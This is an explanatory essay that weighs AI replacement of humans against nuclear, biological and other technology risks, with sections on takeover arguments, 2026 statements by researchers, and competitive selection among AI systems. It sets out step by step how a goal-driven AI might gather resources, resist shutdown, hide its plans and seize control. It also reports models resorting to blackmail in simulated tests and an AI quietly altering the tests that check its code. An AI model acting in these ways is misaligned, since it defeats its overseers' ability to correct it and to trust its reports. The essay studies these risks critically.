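# Could machine intelligence replace humans, and how does that danger compare with other technology risks?

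## What replacement by machines means and how it joined the list of technology dangers

Since the 1990s, writers on human extinction have counted the replacement of people by intelligent machines among the dangers of modern technology, alongside nuclear war, engineered disease and runaway global warming. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, drew up an early list of this kind in *The end is nigh* (1996), which went through the ways humanity might die out within five centuries. He began with nuclear and biological war, the loss of the ozone layer, a runaway greenhouse effect, environmental collapse and new diseases. He then listed supernovae, comets and asteroids, and physics experiments that might convert the Earth into exotic matter or set off a bubble of destruction spreading at nearly the speed of light. He also feared a genetically modified organism that chokes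 out all other life, and "grey goo", a swarm of tiny self-copying machines that nanotechnology might produce.

Leslie thought that grey goo was probably two or three centuries away and that ordinary full-sized computers posed "the main threat in the near future". He gave three reasons, only the last of which concerns replacement: computers control nuclear weapons to a degree that governments keep secret, they run information systems that might break down catastrophically, and many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expected them to overtake humans during the coming century. Several of these researchers, he reported, suggested that it might then be good if computers replaced all humans, since computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this. Leslie, who doubted that computers would ever be conscious, thought the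 suggestion might be bad philosophy, which he counted among the threats.

### Work, control and existence

"Replacement" can refer to three outcomes that are easily confused. Replacement in work means that machines do the tasks people are now paid to do. Replacement in control means that machines rather than people make the decisions that shape society, though people may still be alive. Replacement in existence means that humans die out and machines remain, an outcome Leslie's researchers were prepared to welcome.

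Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a world in which machines replace humans at work but humans stay in control. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots to run farming and manufacturing while almost all humans worked to amuse one another. Because robots buy nothing frivolous, money would accumulate with the owners of industry and run short among everyone else. Human voters would then tax the robot companies and pay out the proceeds as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Robots would have no vote. Their makers would build the law into them as motives, and lawful companies would have a built-in duty to suppress any that broke the law. Moravec assumed that voters could control companies far more intelligent than themselves, but gave little reason to believe this beyond the claim that machines can be designed to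 enjoy serving. Still, his account is coherent, which shows that humans would not necessarily lose control just because machines took over their work.

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, had imagined almost the reverse in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* signed "Cellarius". He predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and that man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Yet man "will continue to exist, nay even to improve", because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. In Butler's world, humans lose control but keep their lives and their work.

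Even if humans keep control of machines, most people might not survive. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a passage on this point by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people, so that nobody needed human labour. Either the machines would make their own decisions or a tiny elite would control them. The elite would have no use for everyone else and might exterminate them, lower the birth rate until they died out, or keep them as contented dependants. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning.

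### Existential and catastrophic risk

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, supplied the vocabulary that most later writers use for such outcomes. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable, for example, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

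The definition is about intelligent life that began on Earth, which need not be human. Machines that outlive their makers may well qualify. If so, the death of every human would not meet the first half of the definition as long as the machines carried on. Whether it met the second half would depend on what the machines went on to do, and on what one thinks the potential of intelligent life consists in. But Bostrom's next sentence adds that in an existential risk "humankind as a whole is imperiled", which favors a more human-centered reading. Many people use the term explicitly that way, to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. On that usage, replacement in existence is an existential disaster by definition, however admirable the successors were. Someone who thinks worthy machine successors would be no disaster can accept Bostrom's wording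 and reject the human one, so the choice of definition is already part of the dispute over replacement.

Replacement in control is harder to classify under either wording. Butler's well-fed, domesticated humans are alive, but whether they have permanently lost their potential depends on whether they could ever take back control, and on how much one thinks they could achieve without it. Replacement in work, as Moravec described it, is not an existential disaster.

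A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life that humanity could survive. Bostrom's corresponding category, "global endurable" risk, is a little wider because it also includes severe recessions and losses of biodiversity. A world war with conventional weapons belongs in this category, as does a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom set no minimum death toll for a catastrophe, and people who run surveys on the subject choose their own thresholds. Writers also use the term differently. According to the legal scholar Edward Parson's review of *Catastrophe* (2004), its author, the American judge Richard Posner, applied "catastrophic" to risks that could at worst end advanced civilisation, all of humanity or life on Earth. Much of what Posner called catastrophic is therefore existential in Bostrom's terms.

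Bostrom judges whether something is a risk by the best knowledge available at the time, so the danger need not be physically real. Before the first atomic explosion, there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be sure then. By the same reasoning, a writer can take machine replacement seriously without claiming to know that such machines are possible.

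### Superintelligence and alignment

A superintelligence is a machine that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is superhuman only at chess. The term refers only to ability, so a superintelligence may or may not have feelings or a body. Richard Posner has remarked that a robot could be destructive without being conscious. MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, includes the remark in its set of extracts, *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*.

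Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Bostrom gave an example of failure, though he did not use the word "alignment". Someone asks a superintelligence for the answer to a question in mathematics. To work it out, the machine rebuilds the whole solar system as one enormous computer, and the person who asked dies in the process. The machine works as designed, but its makers have mistakenly elevated, in Bostrom's phrase, "a subgoal to the status of a supergoal". They wanted the answer as one small part of a good life for people, but made it the machine's only goal. Nobody in the example first loses a job or a vote to a machine, so extinction need not follow a gradual loss of work and then of control.

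Bostrom's disaster scenario depends on the machine's intellectual advantage giving it enough power to carry out its plan. How much power over the physical world intelligence alone confers is one of the main points in dispute. Even a successfully aligned machine could be dangerous, because it could faithfully pursue the aims of the wrong people. Bostrom also considered that a small group that controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals might permanently impose its own idiosyncratic values on the world.

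Moravec's idea of building the law into robot companies as a motive was an early proposal for AI alignment. He conceded that the companies would sometimes interpret those laws creatively, and expected a period of tuning to make them follow the intended spirit. He also allowed that accident or human malice could produce a rogue machine with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals. He wanted the other machines to police it, which works only if most of them behave as intended and the rogue is not much stronger than they are.

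### From Butler to Posner

Butler reached his conclusion by applying Darwin's theory to machines, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He argued that usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, and that people were daily adding to the "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would serve machines as intellect serves us. He acknowledged that machines could not reproduce without human help, and that they would be as badly off without people as people would be without animals, or worse. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, but machines' dependence on people remains a serious objection to replacement in existence.

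The mathematician Alan Turing gave the idea a technical basis in *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), a talk for BBC radio. He argued that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough storage, speed and the right program it can imitate any other calculating machine. If a brain is a machine of that sort, a computer can imitate a brain. Turing admitted that nobody knew how to write the program, and guessed that it would need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer of the day. He warned that a thinking machine might think better than we do, and that even if people kept it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the theoretical possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us, which he said troubles nobody because it would take millions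 of years. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

Moravec shortened the thousand years to about fifty, and was cheerful about the prospect. He extrapolated from the eye, estimating that matching the human retina takes about a billion computations per second and that a whole brain would need the power of a million personal computers of the early 1990s. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so a millionfold gain would take forty years, and he expected robots with human-scale reasoning between 2030 and 2040. The forecast is weakest on software, because hardware as powerful as a brain does not think without the right program, as Turing had already said. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny",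 and insisted that this was "not oblivion". Leslie named none of the researchers who would welcome replacement, but such a view was already in print when he wrote.

Butler and Turing had discussed machines separately from other dangers, comparing them with animals. Leslie considered them alongside bombs and plagues, and estimated the overall chance of human extinction within five centuries. His first guess was about 5 per cent, but he raised it to 40 per cent because of the "doomsday argument", which he credited to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. If humanity dies out soon, roughly one in ten of all the humans who ever live are alive today. If it lasts for many more centuries, the share might be one in 10,000. Being alive today is therefore a thousand times more probable if extinction comes early, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies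 the odds of early extinction by the same factor. Applied mechanically to these figures, the rule would raise 5 per cent to about 98 per cent.

Leslie stopped far short of that. Smith (1998), in a critical notice of his book, reported that the figure there was 30 per cent, and that Leslie kept it low because he thought the universe might well be indeterministic, which would weaken the argument. Others rejected the argument altogether. *Apocalypse not just now*, a review of the same book in the London Review of Books, called the argument a case of "probabilistic illusion", and Bostrom argued that our situation does not meet some of the conditions for applying it. Even if the argument were sound, it would raise the odds of every route to early extinction in the same proportion, so it could not show whether computers or viruses are the greater danger.

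Later lists grouped machines with different dangers. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, kept most of his earlier dangers, added an environmental crisis caused by overpopulation, and this time wrote simply of "computers replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable". Joy put robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together, since the products of all three could copy themselves, and contrasted them with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Bostrom's catalogue of sudden disasters included nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroids and the shutdown of a simulated universe, and he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology above badly programmed superintelligence.

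As far as the institute's researchers could tell, Posner came to the subject knowing only the work of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His opening chapter, *What are the catastrophic risks, and how catastrophic are they?*, divides catastrophes into natural disasters, scientific accidents, other unintended man-made disasters and intentional ones. According to Parson's review *The Big One* (2007), Posner then examined one risk from each category in detail: asteroid impacts, an accident in a particle accelerator, global climate change and bioterrorism. He set aside superintelligent machines and self-copying nanomachines because they would need decades of scientific advance to become real threats.

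He did not think them absurd. Robots with more than human intelligence might arrive in "decades, not centuries", he wrote, and human beings might prove to be "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees". A hostile review in Mises Daily quotes his fear that such robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", which includes both the loss of existence and the loss of control. But because he thought the danger was decades away, he gave it little of the cost-benefit analysis that he gave to asteroids. That choice was defensible in 2004, but it depended entirely on his estimate of when the robots would arrive.

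### Five positions

More than two of those decades have passed. AI systems in late 2026 can hold a conversation, write and test software, solve research-level math problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. People still set their overall goals, and experts disagree about whether any system yet matches humans in all intellectual work.

People hold five broad positions on where this leads. Some think an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against people's will, is the gravest risk from any technology. Others fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step, without any seizure of power, as machines replace them in the economy, culture and government. A third group sees intelligent machines as one of several dangerous technologies, to be judged together with engineered disease, nuclear weapons and nanotechnology. Sceptics reply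 that AI is an ordinary technology with serious but familiar harms, and that replacement by machines is not a separate catastrophe. Defenders of the successor view believe it would be acceptable, or even good, for worthy machines to replace humans.

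## The view that AI takeover is the gravest technology risk

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology above badly programmed superintelligence. By 2014 he had written a book about superintelligence, and several other prominent people have since come to see an AI takeover as the worst thing technology could cause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, warned of it in *Human Compatible* (2019). Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, ranked AI that does not share human aims above engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change in *The Precipice* (2020), a survey of existential risks. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold the most extreme version of the view. In the title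 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "it" means superintelligence.

Supporters of this view disagree widely about the odds. Hinton has put the chance of a takeover at 10 to 20 per cent, which he called a "wild guess" in an interview reported by Fortune. Soares, in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, said that humanity is already headed for literal extinction unless countries agree to a binding freeze on the most advanced research. But they mostly rely on the same two arguments. One compares AI with a new and cleverer species, and the other is about what a capable machine would do in pursuit of almost any goal.

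### The second-species argument

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, set out the comparison with a new species in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better.
2. If another "species" appeared with abilities better than ours, it would come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
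4. AI will therefore dominate humans.

Grace and Young name Bostrom and Russell among the people who have discussed the argument favourably. They illustrate it by asking whether orangutans, given the choice, should have felt safe inventing humans. Few people wish orangutans harm, but loggers and farmers want the forest they live in. Whether orangutans survive now depends on human decisions they cannot influence.

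The conclusion is about control, and extinction does not follow from it without a further premise about what the machines would want, since a dominant species might look after the weaker one. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, an earlier version of the same catalogue, made a stronger claim in its second step, that humans would lose control of the future and the future would then lose most of its value. That stronger claim needs its own defence, which the argument from goals is supposed to supply.

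An obvious objection to the first premise is that intelligence does not seem to bring dominance elsewhere in the animal kingdom. As Grace and Young point out, elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, yet it is not clear that elephants have dominated beetles, since insects live nearly everywhere.

One reply is that this confuses being widespread with being in control. Humans can decide whether elephants and many beetles survive, while beetles have no such control over elephants. If dominance means control, the only clear example is humans, the most intelligent species, and one example is weak support for a general law. Differences in intelligence among other animals seem to give them little control over one another, so the argument also needs a threshold at which intelligence starts to produce technology and the advantage becomes enormous. Soares discussed such threshold effects on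 the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025). Humans have crossed one such threshold, but we cannot tell from other animals whether there is another above us.

A more serious objection is that humans may owe their dominance to culture rather than individual brainpower. Culture here means their ability to communicate and to store what they learn in books, tools and institutions. A clever machine would then face all of humanity and its accumulated knowledge, a much stronger opponent than one person.

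But AI systems start with much of human culture, because developers train them on a large part of what people have written. Developers can then run many copies that exchange information quickly. Besides better thinking, AI Impacts lists speed, number, ease of copying and coordination as separate advantages that machines might have over people. This is a good reply, but it changes the third premise. The premise is now that many systems acting together could use the tools of a civilisation against the people who now run it. This is harder to establish than the claim that a machine could be smarter than a person.

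Another objection is that "cognitive ability" covers many different abilities. A calculator does sums better than any human, but this gives it no power over people. The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further, arguing that because intelligence has many dimensions, it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than a human.

Russell answers, in a passage reproduced in *Book Review* (2020), that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would therefore not be smarter than chimpanzees, but that would not make humans less dangerous to them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar point in September 2026, in an essay quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He wrote that an AI need not match people at everything to become very useful or very dangerous,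 and "just needs to surpass enough" human capabilities.

That refutes Kelly's version, since being better at one thing does not protect the weaker party, but it leaves open which abilities are enough. The calculator has too few, and humans facing chimpanzees have plenty. AI systems that write excellent software but make odd mistakes elsewhere fall somewhere in the wide gap between them. David Leslie, who reviewed *Human Compatible* in Nature, found Russell's account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent" and was not convinced that a second intelligent species would ever arrive. His complaint has some force against any version of the argument that treats intelligence as a single quantity that the machine has more of.

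Finally, the stronger party does not always destroy the weaker. Grace and Young note that powerful countries arguably control less powerful ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. But the colonisers belonged to the same species as the people they ruled and often depended on local labour. The colonised could also learn the colonisers' techniques and catch up, which orangutans could not do with humans. Which case AI would resemble depends on whether machines would still need people and what the machines would be trying to do.

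### The argument from goals

Bostrom contributed two claims to this argument. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, because these are useful for nearly any final goal. In this argument, saying that a machine "wants" something means only that it steers towards it.

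Hinton has given an example that is easy to follow through. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his case of an AI whose task is to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The argument applies to it as follows:

1. *The goal.* The makers want less carbon dioxide so that people will have a better world to live in, but the goal they actually give the machine is a lower concentration of the gas. Making the machine more intelligent improves its plans without changing that goal.
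2. *Resources.* With more money, electricity and computing power, the machine could build more equipment to remove carbon dioxide. It would have the same reason to acquire them if its goal were to cure cancer or win at chess.
3. *Survival.* If its operators switch it off, it removes no more carbon dioxide. It therefore has a reason to prevent them from doing so, although nobody gave it an instinct for survival. It has a similar reason to stop them from changing its goal.
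4. *Concealment.* If the operators would object to its plan, it does better to appear cooperative until they can no longer interfere.
5. *Control.* People burn fuel, and they may also try to stop the machine. Taking decisions out of their hands removes both problems, and killing them may be the cheapest way to do that.

Hinton thinks that only a moderately intelligent machine would get rid of people for this reason. A really smart one would realize that the people who asked for less carbon dioxide hoped to live in the resulting world. This is true, but the machine also has to care about what they want. A fraudster may understand exactly what his victim wants without caring about it. Hinton makes the same distinction when he says that greater intelligence might make us safer if the machine's main concern were our well-being, whereas at present its main concern is to achieve whatever goal it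 has. He adds that even a fairly benevolent superintelligence would often take control simply "because that's the way to get stuff done".

There is some experimental evidence for the survival step. The Financial Express article *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that researchers have found models resorting to blackmail in simulated environments. It adds that these were controlled tests of how models behave when given certain objectives and opportunities, and that they do not show an immediate threat of extinction. They do show that a reason to avoid interference can affect the behavior of real systems, not just hypothetical ones.

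According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but this leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, starting from the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. Even if he is right, developers might reliably choose good goals and succeed in giving them to their machines. No sensible developer would give a powerful system one number to minimise and no other instructions.

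Yudkowsky and Soares try to fill this gap with an account of how developers make AI. Programmers adjust an enormous set of numbers until a modern system's behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. This is why Soares says that AIs are "grown not crafted". On this account, the result is a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour. A superintelligence would have the power to create the world that best satisfied those drives, and people would probably consider that world worthless.

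In an interview with Persuasion, Soares described users who ask an AI to solve a programming problem and find that it changes the test that checks the answer. When they complain, it admits the mistake, then does the same thing again and hides it. Soares concludes that the AI in some sense knows what its users want and does something else anyway. If the user reports are accurate, this is a real case of an AI understanding a request without obeying it, but such behavior is far from a settled preference for a world without people.

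*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disputes Soares and Yudkowsky's account of training. They compare training with evolution, which shaped people to have descendants but produced creatures with many other interests. The essay argues that people do care about something close to passing on their genes, so the comparison may be encouraging. It also cites research as evidence that models trained to follow instructions on narrow kinds of task, such as answering questions in English, generalise the habit well. Its author tried tricky and unfamiliar ethical dilemmas on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and found the answers much like those of a trustworthy human.

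The usual reply is that today's systems behave well because the problem is still easy. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, people can still understand what current models are doing by reading their work, and the difficulty begins when they no longer can. A system that behaves well while its supervisors can check it may not do so afterwards. This is reasonable, but it makes the pessimistic case hard to test, since its supporters can discount almost any good behaviour before that point. Lawfare's reviewer wrote that the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares "remains unproven", and that seems right. They have described a plausible way for things to go wrong, but have given much weaker grounds for thinking that nothing else could happen.

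### Stable goals and conflicting ones

The argument from goals assumes that the machine has goals and keeps them, but it may have only habits. A system that pursues different things in different contexts has no lasting goal, and therefore no reason to gather resources for next year. The "tangle of drives" described by Yudkowsky and Soares makes this objection harder to dismiss, because such drives would not obviously add up to a lasting goal.

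One answer is that money is useful to a person with ten conflicting ambitions as well as to a person with one. Another is that companies are working to make their systems more persistent, because persistent systems sell. A system that works on a difficult task for several days has to keep pursuing the same aim throughout. Hinton complained to Channel 4 News that the big companies concentrate on making AIs more intelligent and more determined to achieve their goals, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian report of the interview.

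But a machine whose goal is to finish a report and then stop would gain something from extra computing power and very little from conquering the world. The takeover argument depends on at least one powerful system having goals that extend far beyond its assignment. Nobody knows how likely ordinary training is to produce such a system, and much of the disagreement about the odds of takeover is over this question.

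Such systems might appear and have goals that conflict with ours, but AI Impacts notes that people also have conflicting goals, some of them bad, and still manage to coordinate. Grace and Young add that the argument for AI risk also seems to apply to corporations, which pursue their own goals and are more capable than any individual, yet have not ended humanity.

But people who coordinate usually need one another and are roughly matched in strength. If one cheats, the others can go elsewhere or call the police. A corporation is also made of people, who need food and air and would mostly refuse to help it destroy them. According to Fortune (2025), Hinton has said that the only example he can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, and he proposed that developers give AI something like a maternal instinct. He overstates how rare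 such control is, since voters and employers constantly direct people who are cleverer than they are. But those differences in intelligence are small, and the cleverer people still have to live under the same laws.

The reply therefore applies only to machines that could do without human cooperation. It also depends on the machines siding with one another. Several AI systems with incompatible goals might have good reasons to keep to contracts and laws, which could benefit people.

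### Compared with a nuclear war or a pandemic

Someone who accepts both arguments might still ask why a takeover would be worse than other ways of killing billions of people. Supporters of the view give four reasons, some stronger than others.

The first is that an AI can plan. A nuclear missile cannot think of a new way around a defence, and a virus changes only through blind mutation and selection. Neither can anticipate what people will try next. An intelligent opponent could study the defences and look for a weakness their makers had missed, which is why Soares compares the problem with computer security. Humans plan wars and engineered pandemics too, but the people trying to stop them are about as clever as the planners. Once a pathogen is loose, its maker can no longer direct it.

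Deterrence is a less convincing way to distinguish AI takeover from other risks. Nuclear-armed governments have a strong reason not to attack one another because retaliation would destroy cities and people they care about. A program that can copy itself to another data centre has no cities to lose, and it would prepare for threats to switch it off. Yet a virus cannot be deterred either, so this reason distinguishes a takeover from a nuclear war but not from a pandemic. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument from goals, according to which nearly every capable machine would seek resources and continued operation, since a machine with those goals can be threatened with the loss of either. Deterrence would fail if people were too weak to carry out the threat, but the problem would then be the machine's power rather than an indifference to threats.

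Distance protects some people in most disasters. A nuclear war would do its worst damage around the targets and through the cold and hunger that might follow, and people far from the fighting would have a better chance of surviving. An island that closed its ports early enough might avoid a pandemic altogether. Unlike fallout or a virus, a hostile AI might seek out survivors if it thought they could one day threaten it or if it wanted their land. But an AI that had already secured control might ignore a few thousand islanders, who would then survive without regaining any power.

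Permanence is the strongest of the four. After a war or an epidemic ends, people can start to rebuild if enough of them are left. After a takeover, the AI would still be there and would have every reason to prevent a recovery. Hinton made this point to the Guardian in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he said the unique problem with AI is that humanity gets no second chance if AI takes over. Soares likewise says there are no retries with superintelligence. This matters for the comparison with other technologies because people have usually made them safe by learning from accidents.

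Hinton does expect some accidents first. In the Channel 4 interview he likened the July 2026 attack by AI agents on the software company Hugging Face to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and said that a Chernobyl would follow and might bring people to their senses. This is somewhat hopeful, because if we survived an AI disaster that large, we would have a second chance before the final failure. How much worse AI is than other dangerous technologies depends heavily on whether such warnings come and whether anyone acts on them. Yudkowsky and Soares are more worried that the first attempt at a real superintelligence will be the last.

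The comparison is also complicated because an AI might use the other dangerous technologies to take over. Hinton warned in the same interview that a superintelligence could create new viruses or get into the systems that control nuclear weapons.

### Who held this view in 2026

The most widely read statement of the view in 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In his opening message, which his Anthropic colleague Marks reposted, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In another post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe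 it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "no other human activity poses this level of danger."

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI could kill all humans. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that the figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast.

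Hubinger's figure also covers a longer period than Coxon's warning. "The end of the decade" was a little over three years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to about 2036. A 10 per cent risk over ten years averages about 1 per cent a year, but Hubinger later said that the risk from today's models is low, so he must expect most of the danger to come from later, more capable systems. He did not say how he arrived at the number, or how likely he thought other disasters were. Coxon explicitly compared AI with other human activities, but gave no figures.

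Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He said that more senior developers tend to be more worried. He also wrote that developers can nudge AIs towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. To the extent that they have a plan, he said, it is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their own successors better than people can align today's models. According to Marks, developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible competitors would otherwise build the technology first.

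Marks is in a position to know his colleagues' views, though he gave no survey to support his claims about them. According to CBS News, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing frontier AI development. Concern therefore extends well beyond a few individuals, though some signatories may not expect extinction or think AI is more dangerous than every other technology.

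Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. This is a poor explanation of Coxon's behaviour. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, but by November he had promised to give the proceeds to AI safety organisations, as he told the AFP news agency in an interview that appears in Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Sincere people can still be wrong, and those who spend their working lives on a danger may overestimate it, though they have also seen more of the systems than most of their critics have.

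Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objected in September that Hinton's numbers rested on neither science nor research. Hinton largely conceded the point in his Guardian interview. He said that he was not trying to predict anything, only to convey that something extremely serious could happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10 per cent chance of overturning. That is a fair reason to take the risk seriously, but a weaker basis for ranking AI above other dangers, since a ranking needs meaningful numbers. Reports also differ on what Hinton's figure means. Fortune reported it as the chance that AI takes over, while the Chinese account of the Guardian interview described it as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

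Coxon's account of the danger resembles the argument from goals. In October he said that nobody knows how to prevent AI models from developing their own goals, or has the safeguards to stop them from acting on those goals, according to News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). In November, outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading, he told AFP that he thought there was so little time because AIs that build more intelligent AIs might compress decades of research into a few months. If people still did not understand the systems, he said, this could lead to very advanced and potentially very dangerous ones by the end of 2027.

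## The view that people could be displaced without a takeover

Hinton and Coxon fear that machines could take control from people who want to keep it. But people might also give control away through decisions that are each sensible and easy to reverse. A company might let an AI system choose its suppliers, for example, or a minister might let one draft a bill. Some writers fear that millions of such decisions could together cause people to lose control permanently, even if no machine tried to take it.

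Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would spread AI systems that disregard human interests. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

### Selection among AI systems

Like Butler, Hendrycks applies Darwin's theory to machines. Natural selection does not require genes, or even living things. It works on any population that meets three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

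1. *Variation.* Individuals differ from one another.
2. *Retention.* Later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. *Differential fitness.* Some variants spread faster than others.

Web browsers meet all three. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once dominated the market, but it became slow and worked badly with newer websites, so users moved to rivals such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and now offers a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, whose design spread even though browsers have no goals.

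Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet the conditions just as easily. A bank and an army have different needs, so they will adapt their systems differently. Developers build each new system from the code, data and methods of earlier ones, and they copy rivals that do well. Customers keep the systems that perform best and give them more to do. "Fitness" here means only how widely a design spreads, and a design can spread because it is useful or merely because it seems useful.

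The argument becomes alarming only when Hendrycks adds competition. Suppose that two companies give AI agents the same marketing job. The first tells its agents never to break the law, and the second tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and they can also break the law when it is profitable. If the second kind spreads 10 per cent faster in each round of copying, it will outnumber the first by more than a hundred to one after fifty rounds. Hendrycks points out that the number of rounds matters more than the number of years, and that AI systems could go through a great many rounds in one human generation.

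Competition also discourages human supervision. A firm may check its system's decisions carefully at first, but after a year without a serious mistake the checks look like a waste of money, and a rival that has already dropped them can act faster. Armies are under even more pressure, because an army that waits for an officer to approve each of its system's moves may lose to a faster enemy.

Selection could also produce machines that are hard to switch off. Hendrycks imagines one AI system that is easy to deactivate and another that is closely integrated into daily operations. People will switch off the first more readily, so most systems still running years later will be of the second kind. Unlike the argument from goals, this argument does not require a machine to reason about its own survival or have a lasting goal, so the objection that AI systems may have only habits does not apply.

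Hendrycks calls the traits that win this competition "selfish", by which he means behaviour that helps a design spread at the expense of others, whether or not it is intentional. Even an AI that leaves someone jobless often counts. A combine harvester is also selfish by that standard, and few people think harvesters threaten civilisation. Showing that selfish systems in this broad sense will spread is fairly easy, but Hendrycks's argument also requires that deception and the pursuit of power help AIs spread, even though customers and courts will be looking out for them.

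His historical evidence is about a slightly different problem, the loss of transparency. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing millions of games, and language models have picked up abilities that their makers neither planned nor expected. At each step, developers gained performance and lost some understanding of how the system worked. This shows that they will give up a safety property under competition, but most customers never notice a loss of transparency, and they are much more likely to notice, and mind, a system that lies to them.

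### Designers and breeders

Butler thought that usefulness to people took the place of natural selection among machines, and this suggests an objection to Hendrycks. People design AI systems, test them and discard the bad ones, so the systems do not evolve in the wild. Breeders turned wolves into Labradors in much the same way, and they can usually produce a gentle dog if they want one.

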